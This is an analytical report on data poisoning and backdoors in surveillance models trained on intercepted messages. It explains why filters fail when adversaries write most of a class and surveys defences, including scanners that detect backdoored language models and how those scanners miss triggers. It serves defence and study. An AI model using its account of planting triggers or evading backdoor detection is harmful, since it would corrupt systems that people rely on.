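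Messages differ from faces in other ways that weaken the argument. An altered photograph still shows the real face, which a better model can learn to recognise, but a false sentence about where a courier lives may contain no trace of the truth, and exposing it may require evidence from elsewhere. Fawkes and LowKey were also public, so the researchers could produce as many altered pictures as they needed to train a defence, whereas a target can keep his method private.

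Newer models are not always more resistant either, especially if they are larger, as Hu and colleagues' results suggest.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also suggest that a company could train only on pictures from before the first poisoning tools appeared. This works because faces change slowly, so a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30. An intelligence service could not do the same with messages, because slang, contacts and plans change too fast.

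In evasion, the defender must commit first and the attacker can adapt, which is the reverse of poisoning. A backdoor combines both, because the target cannot revise the poison but can choose later when to use the trigger.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The US Air Force will have to depend on cyber defences that deny attackers access to its data and its models' answers, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). An intelligence service can deny a surveillance target access to its model, but not to data he writes himself. It can also hide which messages it selects, which features the model uses and when it retrains. Hiding the retraining date may be especially valuable, because a target can make up for a low selection rate by sending more messages but has no way to make up for missing the date.

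Secrecy also keeps out people who might find a weakness before an enemy does. Suciu and colleagues note that RONI, a spam-filter defence that rejects harmful training examples, assumed that attackers would not know the training set. They tested a version of it on 97 successful attacks against the malware detector, and it caught none of the poisoned apps. A service that kept such a defence secret might not discover its weakness until someone exploited it.

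Outside researchers also need to know something about real systems to study realistic attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) observes that academic work on attacking AI often doesn't reflect operational conditions, and that the attacks may fail in real situations. Intelligence services that disclose nothing add to this problem, which leaves them with little relevant research to use. They can let outsiders with security clearances test their models, but far fewer people will look for flaws than if the systems were public.

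Secrecy also makes it harder for the people under surveillance to challenge mistakes. When the Israeli army declined to answer questions about Unit 8200's model, it withheld information that might have helped a poisoner, but it also left Palestinians unable to find out whether anyone checks the model's answers before soldiers arrest them.

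## Why statistical filtering fails when the adversary writes most of a class

An intelligence service cannot stop a target from writing misleading messages, but it can try to remove them before training a model. Most automatic filters assume that honest examples form the majority and that poisoned ones look different. These assumptions are reasonable when a stranger slips a few files into a large public dataset. They are less safe for intercepts, because a target may write most of the messages in a small category, and in his usual style.

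### Contamination of a dataset and of a class

A dataset can have a low contamination rate overall and a much higher rate in one class, as with SKYNET's seven courier examples. Suppose a service holds a million intercepted messages, 1,000 of which announce arms deliveries, and the target wrote 600 of those 1,000 to mislead the model. Those 600 messages make up 0.06% of the dataset but 60% of the arms-delivery class.

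600 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.06% of the dataset

600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% of the class

A filter that compared every message with the whole dataset would not help much here, because all the delivery messages are unusual. If the filter discarded the oddest 1% of the million, it could delete the entire class. Filters therefore usually compare examples within a class, but in this class most of the messages are poisoned.

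The poisoning rate can be even higher for a narrower question. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were poisoned, the rate for the class would be 20%. But if all 200 concerned one road, and only 100 honest messages mentioned that road, two-thirds of the messages about it would be false.

### What a majority does to an average

Suppose each message gives the number of hours until the delivery. The honest figures are spread evenly from 10 to 20, so their median, or middle value, is 15. The target wants the service to expect more warning than it will get, so he writes 60 in all his messages. The table compares two versions of the class, each with 1,000 messages.

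| | 20% of the class poisoned | 60% of the class poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24 hours | 42 hours |
| Median | About 16 hours | 60 hours |
| Distance of honest messages from the mean | 4 to 14 hours | 22 to 32 hours |
| Distance of poisoned messages from the mean | 36 hours | 18 hours |
| Messages that a filter based on this distance discards first | Poisoned | Honest |

At 20%, the middle of the sorted list falls among the 800 honest figures. The target could write 6,000 hours instead of 60 and the median would still be about 16. At 60%, the middle falls among his own figures, so the median is whatever number he chose. An estimate's "breakdown point" is the share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. It is half the data for the median but only a single value for the mean.

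A better formula would not help. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a case in which exactly half the data are real. If the fake half has the same shape as the real half but lies far from it, nothing in the data shows which is which. The same is true of the delivery figures, because the service would receive the same 1,000 numbers if honest senders had written the 600 messages that say "60 hours" and an adversary had written the other 400. A program that uses only the numbers must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

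### A short list of possible answers

The service can still learn something from an honest minority. In list-decodable learning, which Charikar and colleagues studied, a program returns several answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. If α is the honest share of the data, the list ideally contains no more than 1/α answers. In the delivery example α is 0.4 and 1/α is 2.5, so the list has two answers, about 15 hours and 60 hours. The true answer must be supported by 400 messages, and 1,000 messages can contain only two separate groups of that size.

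The method limits the damage from misleading messages because those that resemble the honest ones shift the answer only a little, while those that differ sharply form a group that the program can separate. It works only if the honest messages are reasonably consistent with one another. When they are a minority, the error in estimating their average grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the honest share of all messages. Cutting that share from 40% to 10% would therefore roughly double the possible error. It would also lengthen the list from two answers to as many as ten, because the target could create nine false groups as large as the honest one.

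The service then needs information from outside the data to choose between the answers. Charikar and colleagues find that a learner can choose using a few verified examples, and that the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate answers. If police had watched three deliveries arrive 12, 14 and 17 hours after the messages announcing them, the service could reject the answer of 60 hours, provided those deliveries were typical of the honest ones.

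A method that can learn from a few honest messages can also produce a list of candidate answers. If three honest messages were enough, the service could draw three messages at random from the class, record the answer they gave, and repeat. With 40% of the class honest, all three would be honest in 6.4% of draws. The resulting list would probably contain a good answer, but the service couldn't tell from the list alone which one it was.

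The service also needs to estimate the minimum share of the data that is honest. If it assumes at least 40% when the true share is 10%, the program may leave the correct answer off the list.

### Outlier filters

An outlier filter scores each training example by how unusual it is, discards the highest scorers and leaves the rest for training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*) tested five such filters, all of which estimated what was normal from the same data they were supposed to clean.

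| What the filter measures | Why it can miss poisoned examples |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the class | They can stay just inside the permitted distance |
| The same distance, but only along the line joining the two classes' centres | They can stay just inside the permitted distance |
| How badly a model trained on all the data fits the example | If they are similar to one another, the model learns to fit them |
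| How much of the example lies outside the data's main patterns | If they are similar, they can become one of the patterns |
| Distance from the fifth-nearest example | If they are similar, they are one another's neighbours |

The researchers designed attacks to pass all five filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. The poison equalled 3% of the clean training data. For a spam classifier trained on about 4,100 Enron emails, adding roughly 124 poisoned emails raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. The error rate of a classifier of film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. None of the earlier attacks they tried, which other researchers had designed without filters in mind, got past these defences.

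But the poison had little effect on a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, probably in part because those classes are easy to separate. The results cover only linear classifiers and an attacker who knew the training data, the test data and the training method. In the text experiments, the poisoned examples were lists of word counts that did not have to form readable sentences, so a person might have spotted them.

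Koh and colleagues also warn against defending a model by limiting how much any single example can affect it. A model restricted in this way cannot easily fit a few poisoned examples as exceptions, so training may shift its whole decision boundary to accommodate them.

A surveillance target knows far less than this attacker, and analysts may read what he writes. But he would need less skill if he wrote most of a class, say 60%, because his own text would largely determine what counts as normal in the filter. An attacker with only 3% of the data has to calculate how to look normal.

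### Spectral signatures

Spectral filtering looks for poisoned examples in the vectors a trained neural network computes from its inputs, much as a speaker model computes a vector from a voice. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a trigger that reliably predicts the label will have a large effect on these vectors. The vectors of poisoned examples may then stand apart even if the images themselves do not.

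The defender first trains the network on all the data. For each class, the defender subtracts the average vector from every example's vector and finds the direction in which the results vary most. An example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender then discards the highest-scoring examples, removing one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrains the network.

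The filter was tested on a collection with 5,000 photographs in each of ten categories. In one set of tests, 250 poisoned images were added to one category, equal to 5% of its original size but only 0.5% of the whole collection. The filter often removed all of them. In the least successful case it missed 57, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

The filter's mathematical guarantee applies only if poisoned examples make up less than half of the class. The averages of the poisoned and clean groups must also differ by at least √(6/ε) times the spread within each group, where ε is the poisoned share. That is about 5.5 times the spread when the share is 20% and 11 times when it is 5%. Smaller amounts of poison must therefore stand out more to be covered, although the filter may still work when the guarantee does not apply.

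The delivery messages show what happens when the first condition fails, even if the service correctly estimates the amount of poison. If 20% of the messages were poisoned, the service would expect 200 poisoned messages and remove 300, including all the poison and 100 honest messages. If 60% were poisoned, it would expect 600 and remove 900. The honest messages would have the highest scores, so it would remove all 400 of them and train on the 100 poisoned messages that remained.

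The filter can also fail when most of a class is clean. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, a 2019 paper, tested it on poisoned images designed to resemble the category they were in. The filter was given the poisoned category and could flag 135 images when 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of categories, it found none of the poisoned images.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) also reports mixed results from the spectral filter. In two tests with 5% of the training data poisoned and mislabelled, the network correctly classified only 11% and 13% of images containing the trigger. Filtering raised these figures to 13% and 14%, while accuracy on ordinary images was about 85%. If the researchers had chosen the poisoned images at random and given them all one label, those images would have made up about a third of that category.

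### Backdoors that resemble ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the difficulty isn't specific to any one filter. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a large photograph collection and left the labels correct. A model trained on the altered collection tended to label other things as cats when they had hats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model label it "tennis ball", whatever else it showed, though nobody had planted that trigger. The images alone give a filter no basis for removing the hats and leaving the tennis balls.

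If a man adds a blessing to every message to his mother, the text is identical whether he does it from habit or to create a backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral filtering assumes that poisoned examples separate from honest ones inside the network. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not help the model classify honest ones, an assumption close to the one behind Reject On Negative Impact. Some assume that the features the model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. The delivery class violates this last assumption because it contains 400 honest messages and 600 poisoned ones.

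Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which an additional example changes the model's answers most. To measure this, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of a small image collection. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the images, or 20% in one test where they knew there was more poison. In all eight tests, accuracy on images with the trigger returned to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two or three percentage points.

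In one test with 5% poison, the measurement failed at first because each model trained on half the data, which contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference. The trigger therefore appeared to have no strength. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data. A target who wrote most of a class could cause the same failure, and a service that did not know which messages were poisoned might not realise that it needed smaller subsets.

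Genuine features can also be strong when they are rare. In an example from Khaddaj and colleagues, one more picture of an unusual dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. A new group's word for a weapon could have the same effect in a message classifier, so a filter that removed the strongest feature might delete the messages analysts most wanted.

The argument applies to a defender who knows nothing about the data's structure. Analysts know a lot about how people talk, and they can judge a feature without determining who put it there. A classifier that misses messages about weapons deliveries whenever they contain a blessing needs correcting, even if nobody intended the fault.

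### Training on separate partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits what each poisoned example can do instead of looking for poison. The method divides the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content. It trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every new input. An added example enters only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

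Suppose 1,000 models vote on a message, and 700 label it "delivery" and 300 "other". Each vote that switches from "delivery" to "other" narrows the gap of 400 by two, so after 200 switches the vote is tied. If the rule for ties favours "delivery", the label stays the same despite 200 poisoned examples, and otherwise despite 199. This guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker wrote the examples, but it covers only this message, and the votes on other messages may be closer.

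Even a unanimous vote can withstand only half as many poisoned examples as there are models. Adding models raises that limit but leaves each one less training data. The table shows how many examples could be added or deleted with half the test images still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Task | Models | Accuracy without poison | Added or deleted examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
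| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 56% | 4 |

The photograph models had 50,000 training images between them, but the guarantee covered at most nine poisoned examples. Adding models reduced the protection for photographs and traffic signs because each model became so inaccurate that the votes were close.

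A rare class makes this trade-off much worse. To tolerate 600 poisoned delivery messages, the service would need at least 1,200 models. The 400 honest messages could reach at most 400 of those, so at least 800 models would have no honest example of the class in their training data. Even without any poison, those models would probably vote "other" and outvote the rest. A class rate of 20% would also be difficult. Tolerating 200 poisoned messages requires at least 400 models, and with 400 models, the 800 honest messages would average two per model.

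Levine and Feizi get much better results against label flipping. With 1,000 models on the photographs, the predictions for half the images withstood 392 changed labels, and overall accuracy was 89%. Every model in that version also learns from all the images without their labels, which is safe only if the attacker cannot alter the images. A surveillance target writes the messages himself, so this method would not be safe against him.

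The guarantee also has a gap for backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it assumes that the trigger would not work on a model trained without poison. A tennis ball used as a trigger violates this assumption, and a blessing might too.

Other defences may have little room to improve on partitioned training. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partitioned training comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

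Recent surveys describe no way round these assumptions. Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that attackers craft poisoned examples to blend in with harmless ones and evade anomaly detection. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cites spectral filtering and partitioned training among existing defences. It also describes methods that repair a finished model or detect its triggers, but these need a small set of clean data, as Kim and Lee's defensive poisoning does.

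### The cost of writing a majority

A contamination rate of 60% may be unrealistic because a target also needs his phone to arrange his life and his group's work. The share of a class that is misleading may therefore be far lower than the share he wrote.

To poison a share p of a class, the target must write p ÷ (1 − p) misleading messages for every honest one. Poisoning 20% of the class takes one misleading message for every four honest ones, and poisoning 60% takes three for every two. An analyst must believe that each misleading message belongs in the class, and each could confuse the target's associates or draw more attention to him.

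The adversary can also raise the share of misleading messages by sending fewer honest ones. If a group arranged most of its arms deliveries by word of mouth, as Hamas reportedly did with its orders in October 2023, and only 40 honest messages about them remained on monitored phones, 60 misleading ones would make up 60% of the class. The group would have a reason to keep its real plans off the phone even if it didn't know about the model.

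The service also has some control over the rate, because it decides how broadly to define a class. If it combined this group's 1,000 delivery messages with 9,000 honest ones from other groups, the 600 poisoned messages would be 6% of the total. A filter might then find them, but it might also discard the group's honest messages if they differed from everyone else's. The poisoned messages would still be most of the evidence about that group.

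### Measuring the honest share

To decide whether a filter can work, a service would have to estimate how much of each class is misleading. It could draw a random sample of messages and check them against evidence the target did not produce. If 30 out of 100 proved misleading, the usual 95% margin of error would put the rate for the class between about 21% and 39%, which is less than half. If 45 did, the range would be about 35% to 55%, and the service could not rule out that most of the class was misleading.

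Some messages will be impossible to check. Suppose 30 of the 100 are misleading, 45 are sincere and 25 remain uncertain. The true share of misleading messages in the sample could then be anything from 30% to 55%. Leaving out the uncertain messages would give 40%, but that estimate could be badly wrong if the target prefers claims that nobody can check.

The service would also need to know whether misleading messages look different to its model. It could mix deceptions that analysts had already exposed with verified messages and see whether the filter ranked the deceptions as the most suspicious. A good result would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that the filter could catch deceptions that had fooled the analysts too.

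Partitioned training depends mainly on how many honest examples a model needs to recognise the class. The service could measure this by training on progressively fewer verified messages until accuracy collapsed. If a model needed 100, the 400 honest delivery messages could support only four models, which would tolerate at most two poisoned messages even if all four models agreed.

None of these figures would stay valid for long. A target may change what he says once he learns about the model, so the service would have to draw new samples from what it collects afterwards.

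## Provenance, staged retraining, testing and rollback

An intelligence service can protect a model by recording where each message came from, limiting how many it takes from one person, checking some of them against outside evidence, and keeping older versions of the model. Unlike most statistical filters, these measures don't rely on most of the messages being honest.

### What a record of origin can prove

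If a service computes a cryptographic hash of every intercept on arrival, nobody can later change "Thursday" to "Friday" in the stored text without causing a mismatch. But the hash will still match if the sender meant Friday and wrote "Thursday" to deceive, because it only verifies that the text hasn't changed since it arrived.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on this subject. The agency wrote it with CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance recommends hashes, digital signatures that identify who made each change, and a ledger that people can add to but not edit. It acknowledges that signed information about a media file's origin doesn't by itself show whether the content is "true".

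Records of origin are still useful against a deceptive sender, because without them a service cannot count or remove his messages. A good record would link each recording to its transcript, translation and label, and name the person or software responsible for each. It would also show whether an analyst saw the message because of an earlier model's score, so that engineers could tell which labels depended on that model.

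These records can reveal how the service obtained a message, so it may not want its engineers to see them. It could replace each phone number with a code that stays the same across the dataset. Engineers could then count the messages from one number without knowing whose phone it was.

### Limits on each source

With a limit of 20 messages per phone in each class, a target who sends 100 misleading messages from one phone gets only 20 into the training data. He can evade the limit by using five phones. A limit on each group of people who regularly call one another would be harder to evade, but it would also remove more honest messages.

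The limit hurts small classes most. If three people wrote all 400 examples of a class from one phone each, the limit would leave only 60, and those 60 would be no more trustworthy than before.

For a language model, the limit should apply to the number of documents as well as their share of the collection. One person allowed to write 0.1% of a collection of 100 million documents could contribute 100,000, which is 400 times the number Souly and colleagues used to make their models write gibberish.

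### Outside evidence and trusted sets

A service can check a message about a delivery against a camera on the road, but not against another message from the same group, because the senders may have agreed on the story. Small talk is harder to check because it rarely predicts anything. A service that trained only on confirmed messages would also learn mostly about plots that its other sources had already revealed.

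The messages the service can confirm are most valuable as a trusted set, meaning data whose origin and labels it has verified without relying on the target. The service can use this set to test new models and repair damaged ones. Staff who speak the dialect could write more examples, but their messages may not read like those of a nervous courier.

A trusted set has to be large to reveal narrow failures. If poisoning makes a model miss 1% of operational messages, the service needs about 300 verified operational messages for a 95% chance of including at least one that the model misses. If the model misses 0.1%, the service needs about 3,000.

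### What the official guidance leaves out

Much of the NSA's guidance concerns data from the web or from other organisations, and it does not discuss intercepted or captured material. Some of its advice still applies directly, such as revalidating a model whenever new data are added, but other parts need changing when the adversary produced the data.

- **Use authoritative sources where possible.** A target is the best source on how he speaks and may be the worst on what he plans.
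- **Do not store suspicious data.** Suspicious messages are often the ones an intelligence service most wants. It can keep them for analysts and leave them out of training.
- **Add more honest data.** The guidance says this works only if the poisoned examples are few. A service also cannot make an armed group write more honest messages.
- **Treat gradual change as probable drift and abrupt change as a probable attack.** The Boiling Frog attack on network detectors was gradual by design.

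NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning comes closer to addressing the problem because it covers attackers who supply correctly labelled examples. It describes targeted poisoning as very hard to defend against and suggests access controls, data cleaning and records of origin. Like the NSA's guidance, it doesn't explain what to do when the records of origin are accurate but the adversary produced the data.

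### Scanning a finished model

TrojAI, the American intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, concentrated on testing finished models, on the assumption that many organisations get their models from others and cannot inspect the training data. Finding poisoned examples in a dataset was mostly outside its scope, but an intelligence service that trains its own model can try to do this as well as test the finished model.

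According to Reese and colleagues, the programme settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

The programme scored detectors by their chance of ranking a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, detectors from four teams scored 1 on models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the lowest score fell to roughly 0.5. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05,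 so weaker backdoors are not always much harder to find.

That matters here because a surveillance target cannot tune his attack, so any backdoor he managed to produce would probably be unreliable. The programme also found that detectors often overfitted to the models in one round and that false alarms remained a problem. It did not cover speech models or language models with more than seven billion parameters.

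Microsoft has since developed a scanner that needs no examples of poisoned models (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model to repeat memorised text, picks out recurring fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

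Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a "low" false alarm rate for its scanner in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but gives no figure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

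The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It is designed for models that generate text, so it would not directly suit a classifier that outputs "operational" or "routine". On a model trained on intercepts, it might also return many genuine repeated phrases, such as greetings, which analysts would have to sort through.

Its central assumption does not always hold either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampled 512 outputs from a model they had backdoored, and only one related to the backdoor. They instead train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained model should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger absent from those prompts. They then give both models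 new prompts and look for the prompts on which the models' internal activity differs most.

The test used 518 groups of prompts, including a few chosen to resemble the triggers. For eight planted backdoors, the method's top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. Random ordering scored 0.01 to 0.02. These scores measure how well the method directs a search, not how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

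An intelligence service would struggle to choose the ordinary prompts. Intercepts might contain the trigger, and the imitation would then learn the backdoor too. If the service used public text instead, the imitation would not learn the dialect, so the two models might differ on every intercepted message.

A service may know which behaviour it fears and want to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a mention of a certain year in the prompt. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

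### One retraining cycle

This example, with invented figures, follows a classifier that a service retrains every month. The new batch has 20,000 labelled messages, 400 of them operational. It includes three problems:

- One phone has sent 100 messages about arms deliveries that will not happen, and analysts have labelled them operational.
- Three phones have each sent 20 messages about moving furniture that end with an unusual blessing. Analysts have correctly labelled them routine, but the senders want the classifier to treat the blessing as a sign of harmlessness.
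- An insider has changed the labels on five operational messages to "routine".

The service holds the batch in quarantine for 60 days. Software first compares the labels with their signatures and finds the five that the insider changed. This check would miss the changes if the insider were the analyst authorised to sign those labels, so the service would also need a second analyst to label a sample.

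The limit of 20 messages per phone in each class then removes 80 of the false delivery messages and none of the furniture messages. By the end of the quarantine, cameras have shown that 12 of the remaining 20 deliveries never took place, and there is no evidence about the other eight. The service leaves the phone's messages out of training, though they may be genuine messages from a smuggler whose driver keeps cancelling.

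Engineers now train a new version and test it on 300 trusted operational messages. The old and new versions each detect 270 of them. The poisoning has no effect on the result because none of the messages contains the blessing.

Next, the engineers run both versions on the new batch and list the messages that only the old version flags. Of these 250 messages, 50 are furniture messages. The old version classifies them as operational because they mention vans and roads, while the new one has learned not to flag them. An analyst who reads the list notices the blessing.

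To find out whether it matters, the engineers add the blessing to the 300 trusted messages and test both versions again. The old version detects 268 and the new one only 90, so the new version is unsafe to release. The engineers can retrain after either removing the 60 messages or adding correctly labelled operational messages that contain the blessing.

| After this step | False deliveries | Furniture messages | Changed labels |
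|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Signature check | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Limit per phone | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Outside evidence | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Trusted test set | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Comparison with the old version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step worked because an analyst could see what the messages had in common. A trigger based on sentence structure would be much easier to overlook in a list of 250. Some language-model backdoors also change the output only subtly. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), one test model answers questions normally but adds a remark about whales when its trigger appears, so a test that only checks for correct answers could miss it.

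For the first month after release, the service runs both versions and shows analysts every message that either one flags. If each flags 1,000 messages a day and they agree on 900, the analysts read 1,100 instead of 1,000. During that month, analysts still see everything the old version flags, even if the new one misses it. A patient target could wait until the service switches off the old version, so it might be worth running that version on a sample of messages for longer.

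Because of the delays, the newest training messages are about three months old by the time the new version works alone. A group that changes its slang every few weeks would always be using terms the new version had not been trained on.

### Going back to an older version

If the service discovers poisoning after release, the quickest remedy is to restore an older version of the model. To do this, the service must have kept that version, a list of the messages it was trained on and the software needed to run it. The service also has to work out when the poisoning began. If a target started sending poisoned messages in March and the service noticed in September, restoring the August version would be no safer than keeping the September one.

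Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose each monthly update misses one percentage point more of the trusted messages than the last, and the service rejects an update only if the increase is more than two points. After a year, the model could miss 12 points more without the service having rejected any update. Also comparing each version with the one from a year earlier would reveal the decline.

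An old version, like a frozen baseline, does not know recent slang. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) recommended that the government keep a repository of critical machine-learning resources that it had checked for security. A service that no longer trusted any of its own versions could start from a vetted model in such a repository.

Restoring a model does not recover the messages the poisoned one missed. A service that intercepts 100,000 messages a day would have about 18 million to score again after six months. If the restored version flagged 0.2% of them that the poisoned one had passed, analysts would have 36,000 old messages to read. They would also need to review decisions based on the poisoned version's alerts, including arrests.

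### Repair and unlearning

A service may want to repair the current model instead, to keep what it has learned since. Kim and Lee compared their defensive poisoning with two simpler repairs, each using 128 clean examples. The first trains the model further on those examples. The second does the same after replacing a random half of the model's parameters with those of a clean model, for which a service could use its own older version. The table shows how often a trigger still made the model give rude answers.

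| Model and trigger | Before repair | Further training | Mixing with a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, rare word | 84% | 80% | 10% |
| Llama 2, inserted sentence | 96% | 91% | 41% |
| Llama 2, sentence structure | 96% | 94.5% | 80% |
| Llama 2, writing style | 84% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3, rare word | 49% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3, inserted sentence | 82% | 69% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3, sentence structure | 88% | 80% | 60% |
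| Qwen3, writing style | 61% | 7.3% | 0% |

Further training removed most of the writing-style backdoor but barely affected some of the others. A service that tested its repair only on the writing-style trigger would wrongly think it had solved the problem. Further training worked much better for Souly and colleagues, who used 100,000 clean examples, but few services could check that many messages by hand.

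If the service knows which source was poisoned, it can try machine unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen that source's material. The only sure method is to delete the material from the training data and retrain from a point before the model first saw it. For a large language model, that may take weeks of computing.

Partitioned training reduces the retraining needed to delete data. With 20 models, each trained on its own part of the data, deleting one message means retraining one model. But a target who wrote hundreds of messages probably has some in every part, so deleting them all would mean retraining all 20 models. The service could avoid this by putting all of a person's messages in the same part, but each model would then learn from fewer people.

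Faster methods adjust the existing model to make it less likely to reproduce the deleted examples, but they can act only on examples the service has found. If it has found 30 of 50 poisoned messages, the other 20 may be enough to keep the backdoor working. A model may also have learned a general rule from the deleted text, as the agents trained by Hu and colleagues apparently did, and making it less likely to reproduce that text might not remove the rule.

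It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked. A service can test for the trigger if it knows what it is, but has nothing specific to test if it knows only the source.

The source's influence may also survive outside the model. An analyst may have quoted a false message in a report that the service later used for training. The poisoned model may have selected which messages analysts labelled, or supplied labels itself. Deleting the original intercept leaves this material in place, so the service has to trace every translation, report and label that came from it. If the service did not record where each item came from when it was created, it may have to discard much more than the target wrote.
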